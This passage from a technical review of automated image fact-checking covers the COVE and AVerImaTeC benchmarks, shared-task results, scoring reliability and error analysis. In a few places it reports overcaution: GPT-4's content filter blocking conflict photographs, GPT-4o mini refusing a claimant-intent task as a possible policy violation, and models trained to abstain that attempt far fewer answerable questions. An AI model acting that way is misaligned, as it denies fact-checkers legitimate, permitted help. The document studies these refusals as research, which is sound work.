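| Portuguese | 66.7 / 73.4 | 67.1 / 79.1 | 72.7 / 79.3 | 47.2 / 43.2 |
| Spanish | 73.9 / 78.9 | 60.3 / 64.2 | 63.4 / 56.6 | 47.7 / 12.3 |
| Tamil | 78.4 / 80.2 | 57.6 / 62.3 | 72.9 / 71.7 | 57.8 / 37.4 |
| Telugu | 90.3 / 90.9 | 72.5 / 84.2 | 84.1 / 86.7 | 31.6 / 32.8 |
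| Turkish | 52.2 / 71.5 | 67.3 / 72.6 | 76.8 / 65.4 | 30.2 / 28.1 |

The pages helped GPT-4o mini and Gemini in nine of ten languages. They helped Qwen2.5-VL in seven, and made Llama 3.2 worse in six, including English. Each prompt could hold up to 20 pages, and Llama 3.2 may handle long prompts poorly. Language may also make the task harder, because 65% of the pages are in English, and a model judging a Tamil claim often has to compare it with an English article.

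The table is more reliable for comparisons within a language than between languages. Turkish and Tamil each make up 1% of the claims, probably about 15 in the test set, so a few verdicts could cause the large swings for Turkish. The share of false claims may also differ between languages. If most Telugu claims are false, a model that leans towards "false" will score well on them without understanding Telugu any better.

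### Whether people can use the context

People can also use the context to judge a caption themselves. In the experiment with six students, the group that saw COVE's context was 85.6% accurate, compared with 60.0% for the group that saw SNIFFER's explanations.

Of the 90 new captions, 68 were false, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 75.6%. Before they had any help, both groups scored under 40% because they accepted most captions. The students were not allowed to search the web, and many of the false captions were true ones with a detail or two changed. After getting help, only the group given COVE's context scored above 75.6%. It accepted all 22 accurate captions and caught 55 of the 68 false ones. COVE's context never turned a correct judgement into a wrong one, while SNIFFER's explanations sometimes did.

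One photograph showed the Arena de São Paulo, which the old caption had presented as the site of a British nuclear power station. A new caption read "Arena de Sao Paulo on June 8, 2014". COVE's context included that date. The paper prints only part of SNIFFER's explanation, and that part mentions the stadium and the 2014 World Cup but not the day, so a reader could not have used it to confirm the caption.

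The students with COVE's context also became more confident. They were "highly confident" in 58.9% of their judgements, up from 12.6%, while the other group's share rose from 16.3% to 30.7%. Greater confidence is welcome when the context is right but could be dangerous when it is wrong, and the study didn't test how people respond to a wrong context.

The study used only photographs for which COVE had predicted at least six of the seven items. On pictures like those in 5Pils-OOC, where COVE rarely finds a date, the students would have had much less information. The study also had no group that read the web pages directly, so it can't show whether people would have judged better from the pages than from a summary of them, as GPT-4o mini did.

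## When the system must write the questions itself

The five context questions, like COVE's seven items, are about the picture itself. Checking some claims also requires facts unrelated to it. One claim said a photograph showed Kamala Harris with her parents. Dating the photograph to 2016 answers one of the five questions, but refuting the claim also requires knowing that Harris's mother died in 2009. No fixed list would include a question about her mother, so a system that checks such claims has to write its own questions.

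### Questions and answers for text claims

Researchers first tried this on claims without pictures. The AVeriTeC dataset, from 2023, has 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. For each claim, annotators turned the fact-checker's reasoning into a few questions and answered them from web pages. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, give the example of a politician's claim that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse gas emissions. The annotators asked three questions:

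- What were total emissions in 2007? (7,371 million tonnes.)
- When did they drop? (They were down to 6,472 million in 2017.)
- Did they rise after 2017? (Yes, carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.)

The claim leaves out the recent rise, so its verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The other possible verdicts are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence".

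This format lets readers check each step and lets organisers score the evidence as well as the verdict. In both AVeriTeC shared tasks, a correct verdict counted only if the system's evidence was similar enough to the annotators'.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 63% | 33.2% |
| Baseline | 11% | 20.2% |
| Models allowed | Any | Open models on one graphics card, at most a minute per claim on average |
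| Test of the evidence | METEOR of at least 0.25 | Recall, judged by a language model, above 0.5 |

The claims, the permitted models and the test of the evidence all changed in 2025, so that year's lower score doesn't mean that systems got worse. In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) also ran team AIC CTU's winning system with GPT-4o in place of its open model. The question score, which measures how many of the annotators' questions a system asks, rose from 0.20 to 0.50, but the final score fell from 33.2% to 26.9%. The comparison is rough because nobody had tuned the system for GPT-4o, but it shows that a higher question score doesn't guarantee a higher final score.

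### What AVerImaTeC contains

AVerImaTeC uses the same format for 1,297 claims that combine text and pictures, with about three question-and-answer pairs per claim. One annotator rewrites the claim so it makes sense on its own. A second writes the questions and answers them, using only pages from before the claim. A third, who sees only the questions and answers, gives a verdict. If the two verdicts differ, other annotators revise the pairs and judge the claim again, and the team discards the claim if the disagreement remains. Almost two thirds of the questions are about a picture.

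*AVerImaTeC* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports a κ of 0.742 for annotators' agreement on verdicts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This κ is calculated as if all four labels were equally likely by chance, so 0.742 means annotators gave the same verdict on about 81% of claims. Since most of the claims are false, two annotators would often agree by chance. Fleiss' κ, which corrects for this, is only 0.450.

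When new annotators repeated the work, they recovered 74.7% of the original question-and-answer pairs, so a careful person would probably score about 0.75 for evidence, not 1.

| Part | Claims | Latest claim | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 793 | May 2023 | 1.6% | 95.3% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Development | 152 | July 2023 | 2.6% | 92.8% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
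| Test | 352 | March 2025 | 13.9% | 78.1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

A program that labeled every claim refuted would be correct on 93% of the development claims and 78% of the test claims. Ullrich and Drchal warn that this imbalance in the labels makes the final score a problematic guide to how systems would perform in real use.

### The knowledge store and the baseline

For the 2026 shared task, Cao and colleagues collected pages for every claim in advance, so that teams would not have to pay for searches. A model wrote search queries from the claim and from the annotators' questions and answers. It also wrote misleading queries by changing the names, dates and events in the claim. These queries return pages that look relevant but concern something else, as an open web search would. The organisers then added the pages from reverse image search, about 117,000 images for the test claims, and the URLs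 of the annotators' sources.

Including those sources makes the task easier than a real investigation, because the collection always contains a URL that leads to the answer, though the scraper may have failed to read the page. On the open web, a searcher with the wrong query may never find that page.

The baseline, which uses Gemini 2.0 Flash throughout, works as follows:

1. It writes five questions, with the annotators' questions for the three most similar training claims as demonstrations.
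2. It chooses a way to answer each question. It can look at the picture, read 30 texts from pages that show the picture, read 30 texts about the claim, or pick an image from two candidates.
3. It gives a verdict based on the answers.
4. It writes a justification.

The second step can go wrong when the model picks the wrong method. One of the dataset's original baselines, which used a small open model, tried to answer 30% of its questions from the picture alone, though a picture seldom shows who took it or when.

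### How the score works

The final score is the share of claims for which a system gets both parts right:

score = (claims with the correct verdict and an evidence score of at least 0.3) / (all claims)

The evidence score comes from Ev2R, a method in which a language model compares the system's evidence with the annotators'. In the text-only version, the model splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and checks which of them the system's evidence supports:

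recall = (annotators' facts that the system's evidence supports) / (all of the annotators' facts)

The AVerImaTeC organisers turned each question-and-answer pair into a statement, sometimes with an image attached. The judge, the open model Gemma 3 27B, first compares the text. If the text matches and the annotators' statement has an image, the judge rates how similar the two images are from 0 to 10, and a rating below 8 cancels the match.

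The threshold of 0.3 is fairly lenient. If a claim has three reference statements, which is about the average, matching one of them gives a recall of 0.33 and meets the threshold. With four statements, a single match gives 0.25 and falls short.

Because the score measures only recall, irrelevant evidence does not lower it. A system may submit up to ten pieces of evidence per claim, each up to 1,500 tokens long, so it makes sense to submit ten. The three best teams averaged about ten, while the baseline submitted five.

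### The 2026 results

Six teams took part in the final test, and all of them beat the baseline.

| Team | Main model | Question score | Evidence score | Pieces of evidence per claim | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.890 | 0.536 | 10.0 | 0.5455 |
| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.370 | 0.463 | 11.2 | 0.5369 |
| AIC CTU | GPT-5.1 | 0.807 | 0.325 | 9.8 | 0.3466 |
| XxP | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.390 | 0.270 | 7.5 | 0.2557 |
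| REVEAL | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.632 | 0.277 | 7.6 | 0.2358 |
| fv | Not described | 0.289 | 0.163 | 3.0 | 0.1591 |
| Baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.555 | 0.171 | 5.0 | 0.1136 |

The winner got 192 of the 352 claims right and the runner-up 189, so the two are practically level. Their designs are very different.

HUMANE's system, VILLAIN, by Jung and colleagues, finds its evidence before it writes any questions. Three model calls condense the evidence into reports, and another call writes five question-and-answer pairs from them. That call runs four times, with the earlier pairs in the prompt to avoid repetition. A last call receives the claim and all 20 pairs, but not the pages, then picks the ten best and gives a verdict. For the photograph that supposedly showed a 101-year-old mother, the questions covered who the people were, where the story came from, whether a woman could give birth at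 101 (the oldest recorded mother was 66) and when the woman in the photograph had died. Her death has little to do with the claim, but unnecessary questions don't lower the score.

ADA-AGGR, by Upravitelev and colleagues, writes one question per claim. It runs every type of search on every claim, because a model that chose between tools might choose badly and spoil the later steps. Another model call answers the question from each retrieved image and discards irrelevant images. The system bases its verdict on the retrieved text and the remaining images.

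AIC CTU's system, by Ullrich and Drchal, calls GPT-5.1 once. In that call, the model writes up to ten questions, answers them from the sources, rates each of the four verdicts on a five-point scale and picks the most likely one.

Cao and colleagues conclude that closed models still have a clear advantage over open ones. The three best teams did use closed models, but the results on the development claims are less clear. HUMANE's system scored 0.532 with the open Qwen3-VL 32B, more than ADA-AGGR with Gemini 3 Pro (0.454) or AIC CTU with GPT-5.1 (0.375). Even with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, it scored 0.421. System design therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the model is open or closed.

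Scores still depend heavily on the model, even when the system design is the same. HUMANE's system scored 0.634 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.272 with the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. In ADA-AGGR's own tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.447, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.307, less than the open Qwen3-VL 8B (0.367).

Fine-tuning an open model improved only some measures in the ADA-AGGR experiments, though Cao and colleagues say ADA-AGGR showed that fine-tuning open models can improve performance. Training Qwen3-VL 8B on the AVerImaTeC training claims raised its plain verdict accuracy from 69.7% to 71.1%, but its final score fell from 0.367 to 0.336. The training claims are almost all false, and Upravitelev and colleagues suspect that the model learned to favor the "refuted" verdict.

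Shrinking the images to an eighth of their size cut ADA-AGGR's time per claim from 475 seconds to 76 and lowered the final score only slightly, from 0.336 to 0.331.

### What makes a good question score

HUMANE and AIC CTU had the highest question scores, and both put demonstrations from the training claims in their prompts. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that demonstrations lead to better questions. Demonstrations probably help a little, as in the dataset's first tests, where baselines with them did slightly better overall than those without. But the 2026 baseline also had three demonstrations and scored only 0.555.

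The number of questions is probably more important. The question score measures recall, and a typical claim has about three reference questions, so a system that asks one question can cover about a third of them. ADA-AGGR's 0.370 is therefore close to the best it could do, and doesn't mean its questions were poor. HUMANE and AIC CTU could submit up to ten questions. Both also wrote their questions after finding the evidence, which makes it much easier to see what a fact-checker would have asked.

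A high question score is a poor predictor of the final result. ADA-AGGR came second with 0.370. REVEAL, by Tariq and Kementchedjhieva, asked far more of the annotators' questions than XxP did, but finished behind it. Jung and colleagues found that removing the reports from their system lowered the evidence score but raised the question score, from 0.803 to 0.848 with Qwen3-VL 32B. Cao and colleagues use the question score only for reference, which seems right.

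It is also unclear whether a system should write all its questions at once or one after another. Writing them in turn makes sense when one answer leads to the next question. In the Harris case, the date of her mother's death matters only once a checker knows the photograph's date. REVEAL writes one question, searches, summarises what it has found and uses the summary to write the next question, until it has enough information or has to try another line of inquiry.

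The dataset's first baselines included both approaches, with mixed results. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, writing the questions one after another lowered the question score from 0.42 to 0.33 but raised the evidence score from 0.15 to 0.22. With small Qwen models, it lowered the evidence score from 0.18 to 0.12, and open models often repeated their questions. None of the 2026 teams ran this comparison, and a stronger model may well benefit more from this approach.

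### Are the questions and answers needed at all?

XxP's system, by Tsoneva and colleagues, writes questions but submits the retrieved passages as evidence instead of answering them. It came fourth, slightly ahead of REVEAL, which does answer its questions. The two systems also use different models and searches, so this result alone shows little about whether answering the questions helps.

Upravitelev and colleagues tested the point directly on the 152 development claims, using their fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B.

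| Version of ADA-AGGR | Evidence score | Final score | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.267 | 0.336 | 475 |
| Without the question | 0.249 | 0.342 | 337 |
| Without answers from the images | 0.263 | 0.314 | 301 |

Dropping the answers lowered the final score by about three claims, and dropping the question raised it by about one. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, while the time saved is considerable. The time reported for the version without answers may be a copying error, because the paper gives exactly the same time and verdict accuracy for another version. The test is also weak evidence about systems that rely more on questions, since ADA-AGGR asks only one question and answers it only from images.

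In AIC CTU's tests, the form of the evidence made a larger difference. Ullrich and Drchal compared three ways of writing it.

| Form of the evidence | Question score | Evidence score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Question followed by answer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| One complete statement | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

An answer such as "Yes, in 2016" means little without its question, so the judge probably can't match it to a reference statement. Putting the question in front raised the final score by about 12 claims. The answers-only version also had no images attached, which may account for part of the gap. Complete statements did about as well as questions with answers, even though the model sometimes put its image references in the wrong place. HUMANE avoids the problem by telling the model to write each answer as a full statement. A newsroom tool should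 do the same, because an editor may see an answer on its own.

These results might suggest that a system could skip writing questions, but the knowledge store hides much of their value. Akhtar and colleagues looked at how often a search finds complete evidence for the same 20 text claims from AVeriTeC:

- Searching for the claim itself found it for 6 claims.
- Searching with questions written by a model found it for 9.
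- Searching with questions written by annotators found it for 16.
- Running all the queries used to build the knowledge store, including those based on the annotators' answers, found it for 19.

Twenty claims is a small sample, but the gap between 6 and 16 is large. AVerImaTeC built its store the same way, so a team that searches it with only the claim still benefits from the annotators' questions. On the open web, a system would have to write those questions itself, except for reverse image search, which needs no question to find pages with the picture. Good questions therefore matter most for the parts of a claim that the picture can't settle.

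### How far to trust the evidence score

Every final score depends on the judge's decision about the evidence, so it matters whether people would agree with that decision. After each shared task, participants rated samples of the submitted evidence for coverage of the annotators' evidence and relevance to the claim. The table gives the rank correlation between these ratings and the automatic score, and the last row gives the agreement between two human raters.

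| Comparison | Coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC 2024, METEOR and people | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| AVeriTeC 2025, Ev2R and people | 0.404 | 0.244 |
| AVerImaTeC 2026, Ev2R and people | 0.310 | 0.319 |
| AVerImaTeC 2026, two people | 0.499 | 0.529 |

The 2024 METEOR score was almost unrelated to human judgments. In one case, evidence that contradicted the annotators' numbers scored high because it used similar words. Systems could also raise their scores slightly by repeating questions. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues added two extra copies of each of the baseline's questions, its final score rose by half a point.

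Ev2R is a clear improvement, but for claims with images, its scores match people's much less closely than people's scores match each other. Its 2026 Pearson correlations with people are 0.325 for coverage and 0.355 for relevance, compared with 0.516 and 0.578 between people.

Any comparison with reference evidence penalises a system that reaches the same conclusion using different evidence. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of a claim about alcohol consumption in South Africa. One checker might look up the country's rank in Africa and another the average number of litres per person. Either fact could settle the claim, but neither contains the other. Ev2R can match evidence that is worded differently, but it can't give credit for a fact the annotators didn't record.

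The automatic score may also underrate the evidence from HUMANE, the winning system, because HUMANE submitted only text. Some of the reference evidence includes the picture from the claim. Raters often thought the picture was unnecessary because the text was sufficient, but the automatic judge may have counted its absence as a fault. The correlation between the automatic score and people's coverage ratings was only 0.06 for HUMANE's evidence, compared with 0.575 for REVEAL's. These figures are very uncertain, however, because the organisers sampled only 25 claims per team.

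Ullrich and Drchal have a similar worry. Their answer-only version, which never pointed to an image, scored closer to their other versions than they expected. They suspect that their system and the scoring program handle images differently, and that even a small mismatch could affect the score a lot.

The choice of judge also affects the evidence score. Upravitelev and colleagues' Gemini 3 Pro version got 0.298 on the development claims with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, and 0.386 on the official leaderboard. The final scores were almost the same, at 0.447 and 0.453, so the threshold hides some of the difference in evidence scores.

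Even the same judge doesn't always give the same result. Jung and colleagues scored their system five times on the development claims, and the final score had a standard deviation of 0.023. The plain verdict accuracy didn't vary, which suggests the system's output stayed the same and only the judge's decisions changed. The test set is larger, so the standard deviation there should be smaller, perhaps 0.015. That is still more than the 0.009 gap between HUMANE and ADA-AGGR, so their order could easily change if the organisers ran the scoring again.

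Tariq and Kementchedjhieva object to the threshold itself. A system that correctly debunks a claim from partial evidence gets no credit, and they argue that this hides how useful it is in practice. REVEAL gave the correct verdict for 73% of the development claims but had a final score of 0.303, and HUMANE gave the correct verdict for 90.8% but had a final score of 0.634. Plain accuracy would be no better, because so few of the development claims are true that calling them all refuted would beat both systems. The evidence condition keeps that strategy from winning, so removing it would make the results meaningless. It would be better to add more true claims and have people check the evidence in doubtful cases.

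The ranking of the teams is more reliable than the score for any one claim. Cao and colleagues ordered the systems by the human ratings, and the result largely matched the leaderboard, so the large gaps, such as the one between the top two teams and AIC CTU, are probably real.

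## How answers go wrong and how to tell

The right way to fix a low-scoring system depends on why it fails. A better model won't help much if the search missed the page with the answer, nor will more searching if the model had the page and misread it. To find causes, Tonglet and colleagues read GPT-4's answers for 100 random test pictures from 5Pils and sorted the answers into categories. GPT-4 had received each picture with up to three pages and no demonstrations. The counts below assume a total of 285 answers, which fits the percentages.

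| Outcome | Share | Answers | How it looks to the user | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least partly correct | 31.9% | 91 | A specific answer | Find the passage or visual detail behind it |
| Right to abstain | 20.4% | 58 | "Not enough information" | Read the pages and find no answer |
| Wrong to abstain | 10.2% | 29 | "Not enough information" | Read the pages and find the answer |
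| Wrong, from irrelevant text | 17.9% | 51 | A specific answer that appears in a page | See whether the passage is about the picture |
| Wrong, from the picture | 4.2% | 12 | A specific answer that appears in no page | Ask again with the text alone |
| No reply because of the content filter | 13.7% | 39 | An error or an empty reply | Send the request to a model without the filter |
| Contains misinformation | 1.8% | 5 | An answer that agrees with the claim | Look for an older page with the picture |

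GPT-4 gave 159 actual answers, of which 91 (57%) were at least partly correct, including 58 (36%) that were fully correct. A fact-checker would have to verify every answer, though starting from a candidate answer is quicker than starting from nothing.

The team sorted LLaVA's answers for 100 test pictures in the same way. LLaVA was fully correct less often than GPT-4 (13.6% against 20.4%) but partly correct more often (18.6% against 11.6%), so each model was at least partly correct about 32% of the time. But LLaVA rarely abstained and had no content filter, so nearly all its other replies were wrong answers. Of the answers it gave, the share that were at least partly correct can't be far above a third. The date score, Δ, ranks LLaVA well ahead of GPT-4 and so doesn't reflect LLaVA's larger share of wrong answers.

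GPT-4's failures also varied by question:

- **Location and motivation** had most of the correct answers. GPT-4 almost always offered a motivation, but it sometimes abstained on location.
- **Source** had many wrong answers that came from the text.
- **Date** had many abstentions, even where the picture and the pages gave clues to the period.

Tonglet and colleagues find the result for dates surprising, because a flag, a uniform or a famous face should help to date a picture as well as locate it. They suspect that GPT-4 had learned less about time than about geography. GPT-4 may also have given more cautious answers about dates, because a decade is an odder short answer to "when" than a country is to "where".

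### When the model doesn't answer

GPT-4 abstained 87 times, and in a third of those cases the material contained the answer. One picture showed Jean-Bédel Bokassa's coronation as emperor in central Africa in December 1977. The evidence named the event but not its date, and GPT-4 declined to give one. COVE's Wikipedia step is meant for such cases. A simpler remedy is to ask separately what the pages state and what follows from it, so that users can see which kind of answer they have.

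Most of the correct abstentions probably occurred because the search missed relevant pages. Tonglet and colleagues conclude that retrieving more evidence should come first, which seems right for those 58 cases. It would do little for the other 29, where the model already had the evidence it needed.

*LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a study of text questions, reports that many models gave plausible but unsupported answers when the evidence was insufficient, while some abstained on questions they could have answered. Small models such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were especially likely to abstain too often. COVE uses a closely related model of the same size, so some of the items it leaves blank may reflect this tendency more than a lack of evidence. Running COVE with a larger model on the same evidence would test this.

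Training a model to abstain more may not solve the problem. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two models trained with a method called Trust-Align to abstain when the retrieved documents lack the answer.

| Model | Correct answers, before and after | Accuracy on questions attempted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 49.1% / 22.7% | 50.3% / 52.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 57.9% / 24.5% | 60.5% / 57.4% |

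Dividing the first pair of figures by the second shows that the trained models attempted about 43% of the questions, down from 96% or more. Their accuracy on the questions they attempted hardly changed, so they answered less often without getting better at recognizing which questions they could answer. The test is a little unfair to Trust-Align because it also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge. Fact-checkers might prefer a model that sticks to the documents, but they would still want it to withhold wrong answers before correct ones.

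A refusal is a different failure, because it reveals nothing about the evidence. The content filter mostly blocked pictures of conflict and violence, which fact-checkers see constantly. Excluding the 39 blocked requests raises GPT-4's share of at least partly correct answers from 32% to 37%. The team had turned the filter off when GPT-4 extracted the reference answers from the articles, so the blocks came from a service setting, not a limit of the model. In the tests on M4FC by Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o mini often refused to predict a claimant's intent and flagged the task as a possible policy violation.

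*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) counts abstentions using a language model with written rules. Saying "I am not sure" or pointing out a problem in the question counts as an abstention, but a direct answer without enough caveats does not. A test of context questions should also label refusals and technical failures separately, because "I can't help with this image" could otherwise be mistaken for a careful judgement about the evidence.

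### Answers from the wrong page or a misread picture

Irrelevant text caused 51 of GPT-4's 68 wrong answers. The question about an image's source is the most prone to this error, since a news page names many people and organisations that had nothing to do with taking the picture. One check is to make the model quote the sentence its answer came from, so the user can see if it is about the article's author or another photograph. If the prompt includes demonstrations, the check has to cover those too, since models have copied dates from them.

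Only five answers contained elements of misinformation, even though retrieved pages may repeat a false claim. These answers are more dangerous than ordinary errors because they seem to confirm the story under investigation. The 5Pils baseline has no defence against them because it does not assess how reliable a page is. Tonglet and colleagues also note that the pages may contradict one another.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests how small models handle a bad page. For each of 1,000 questions, the model receives five passages and must answer or abstain. In the misleading version, the test replaces the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, and the other four passages contain no answer. As *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) summarizes the findings, an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was merely missing but did not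 solve the problem in the misleading version.

The misleading version closely resembles a page that shows the Kabul photograph with the false caption. The model is given one clear statement and nothing that contradicts it, so it has no reason to abstain. A prompt can't give it a reason to doubt the caption, so the system needs another page or an older copy of the picture. The same test would be easy to build for pictures by changing "Tacloban" to "Kabul" in a page and checking whether the answer changes.

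Models also handle open contradictions between pages poorly, though these should be easier to notice. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* cites a 2026 benchmark that grades evidence in five levels, on which models answered too readily when the evidence conflicted. For pictures, the pages' publication dates settle some conflicts. Trusting only well-known outlets is a cruder solution, and it lowered COVE's accuracy by 2.3 points.

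GPT-4 seldom went wrong by misreading the picture. It did so in 12 answers, all about location or motivation. To check a location, human fact-checkers compare the picture with a map or satellite image of the proposed place. Geng and colleagues tested whether models can do this on 72 cases, each pairing a picture with a candidate place that could be right or wrong. Random guessing would give an F1 score of about 49%. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best model, scored 80.8% with only the place's name, 74.4% with a map and 67.5% with a satellite image. It apparently recognized places better than it matched them to a view from above. Part of the difficulty was that every aerial image had the same zoom level, which suits a town square better than a long aqueduct. For now, it is safer for people to do this check, though much stronger models have appeared since that test.

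### Right answers that the evidence overturns

Retrieved text can also turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. Tonglet and colleagues examined 50 TARA pictures by hand and found that NewsRECON's articles corrected five of Qwen2.5-VL's locations but made six correct ones wrong.

- In three cases, the picture contained the decisive clue, a celebrity or some text on a building. The model had used it, but switched to a place from the articles.
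- In one case, an East Asian emergency doctor led NewsRECON to articles about China. The other people in the picture were from the Caribbean, and the model had correctly placed the scene in Haiti after the earthquake.
- In two cases, the articles were relevant, but the model ignored them and gave a wrong place.

Irrelevant articles therefore explain four of the six. To detect such cases, a system can answer each question twice, with and without the articles, and show a fact-checker both answers if they differ. This takes one extra call per question. The answer from the picture alone deserves more weight when it rests on a readable sign or a known face, small details that NewsRECON tends to miss.

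For dates, the same comparison points to a different main cause, the search for the right event. Of the 50 pictures, 36 had a wrong date. The top three articles contained the right date in only three cases, and the model used it in two of them, so its use of the articles is a minor problem.

### Errors that pass from step to step

In a multi-step system, the error a user sees may come from a much earlier step. Tonglet and colleagues checked 200 of COVE's verdicts on each of two test sets and sorted the wrong ones by cause. The figures are shares of the wrong verdicts.

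| Cause | News photographs | 5Pils-OOC |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong context item | 20.5% | 57.1% |
| – from an irrelevant Wikipedia entry | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| – from a web caption | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| – from the automatic description of the picture | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| – from filling gaps with Wikipedia | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| A missing context item | 54.6% | 36.9% |
| A matching rule | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| The final comparison with the caption | 6.8% | 1.2% |
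| A fault in the test data | 15.9% | 4.8% |

The 57.1% is the share of COVE's wrong verdicts on 5Pils-OOC that were caused by wrong context items, not the share of context items that are wrong. The percentages fit 84 wrong verdicts out of 200, so wrong items caused about 48 wrong verdicts, or 24% of all those checked. Irrelevant Wikipedia entries alone caused about 28.

A wrong item mostly leads COVE to reject accurate captions. For example, it rejected a caption that correctly placed a beach on Edisto Island in South Carolina, because it had placed the photograph in Honeymoon Island State Park. A missing item can lead COVE either to reject accurate captions or to accept false ones. It found neither place nor date for a picture of firefighters, and accepted a false caption about a fire at the Hazelwood coal mine in March 2014 because nothing in the context contradicted it.

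Only one of the 84 errors came from the final comparison. The experiment with the reference context confirms this, since accuracy rose to 95.9%. Replacing one step's output with the correct answer is probably the best general way to locate a fault, although it works only on test data.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) instead follow the evidence through the system. They used a 9-billion-parameter model to check 293 text claims, some from AVeriTeC and the rest from two datasets built on Wikipedia. The system searches a collection, passes up to eight passages to the model and asks for a verdict. Rules then check the verdict and change it to "not enough information" if, for example, the model calls a claim supported without marking any passage as supporting it.

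In the first test, the collections held only passages that annotators had already marked as evidence, so the search could hardly fail. The model received complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence. But the system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that were clearly true or false, and the model had complete evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the model abstained on 15 and gave a verdict on 18, which the rules changed to "not enough information".

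One claim said that Labor Day was incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The model found the right passage, reasoned that the claim was false and marked the passage as refuting it, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage was marked as supporting the claim, the rules changed the verdict to "not enough information", and a user would have wrongly blamed the search.

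On AVeriTeC, the rules lowered accuracy by six points to 65.0%, slightly less than the 66% a program would get by calling every claim refuted. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the same claims had to be checked against full collections. So search matters a great deal in realistic conditions, but a better search would not fix the other errors. The team had used these claims while developing the system, so the exact figures may not carry over to new claims.

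The method is easy to apply to pictures. If a system saves the search results, the pages in the prompt, the model's raw reply and the final answer, a tester can see at which step the right date or place disappeared. For example, information can get lost unnoticed through COVE's hedged verdicts or through limits on the number of pages.

The same study also gives reason to distrust small differences in scores. The team sent the model identical requests for all 293 claims a second time, with randomness turned off, and 20 verdicts changed. Eleven of these changes turned a right verdict into a wrong one or the reverse. A tester should therefore run the same version of a system twice before crediting a new component with a gain of two or three points.

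### Thin or conflicting evidence

Some claims have no clear answer, and systems are very bad at recognizing them. Cao and colleagues report each team's AVerImaTeC score by verdict type. The numbers of claims in brackets are calculated from each label's share of the test set.

| Team | Refuted (275) | Supported (49) | Not enough evidence (21) | Conflicting or cherry-picked (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
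| HUMANE | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| ADA-AGGR | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| AIC CTU | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| XxP | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| REVEAL | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| fv | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Baseline | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Cao and colleagues describe the scores for the two rare verdicts as close to zero. That is fair overall, since the seven systems together got about 11 of 196 attempts right. HUMANE's score of 0.29 comes from two correct claims out of seven. The baseline did best on "not enough evidence", with four of 21 correct, probably because it found little evidence and so gave this verdict more readily. Text-only fact-checking has the same problem. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, no system in the 2025 AVeriTeC task scored above 0.1 on either verdict.

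The training claims include only about 18 with "not enough evidence" and six with conflicting evidence, so systems had little to learn from. The scoring may add to the difficulty, because a system that correctly concludes that the evidence doesn't settle a claim must still match the annotators' evidence to get credit. The paper doesn't report verdict accuracy alone for each type, so it's unclear how many of the zeros come from this rule.

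The table also shows that REVEAL got none of the 49 supported claims right, while the baseline got about 14. This difference isn't visible in the overall scores. REVEAL's "hoax" query and its bonus for pages by fact-checkers may be part of the reason. Scoring each verdict type separately is the simplest check for this kind of bias, and a newsroom could do it with a few dozen true captions of its own.

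### Gaps between regions

GPT-4's results on 5Pils don't show that it does worse on pictures from Africa and Asia, although such pictures make up a smaller part of most training data.

| Area | Date (Δ) | Location (COΔ) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 23.3 | 36.8 |
| Asia | 22.9 | 36.5 |
| Europe | 21.6 | 30.9 |
| North America | 21.5 | 32.7 |
| Oceania | 17.2 | 26.2 |
| South America | 14.7 | 18.6 |

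GPT-4 was slightly better at locating pictures from Africa and Asia than pictures from Europe and North America. It had retrieved web pages to read, and the fact-checkers behind 5Pils work in East Africa and India, so the dataset may favour events with good web coverage there. Scores were lowest for Oceania and South America, but only a few pictures come from those regions. The location scores for these two regions were identical in all three runs, which shows only that GPT-4 repeated its answers.

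COVE has a regional gap, which starts with irrelevant Wikipedia entries for pictures from Africa and South Asia. For those regions, a system could skip the entries or require a closer match. Running COVE on 5Pils-OOC without these entries would show whether skipping them helps.

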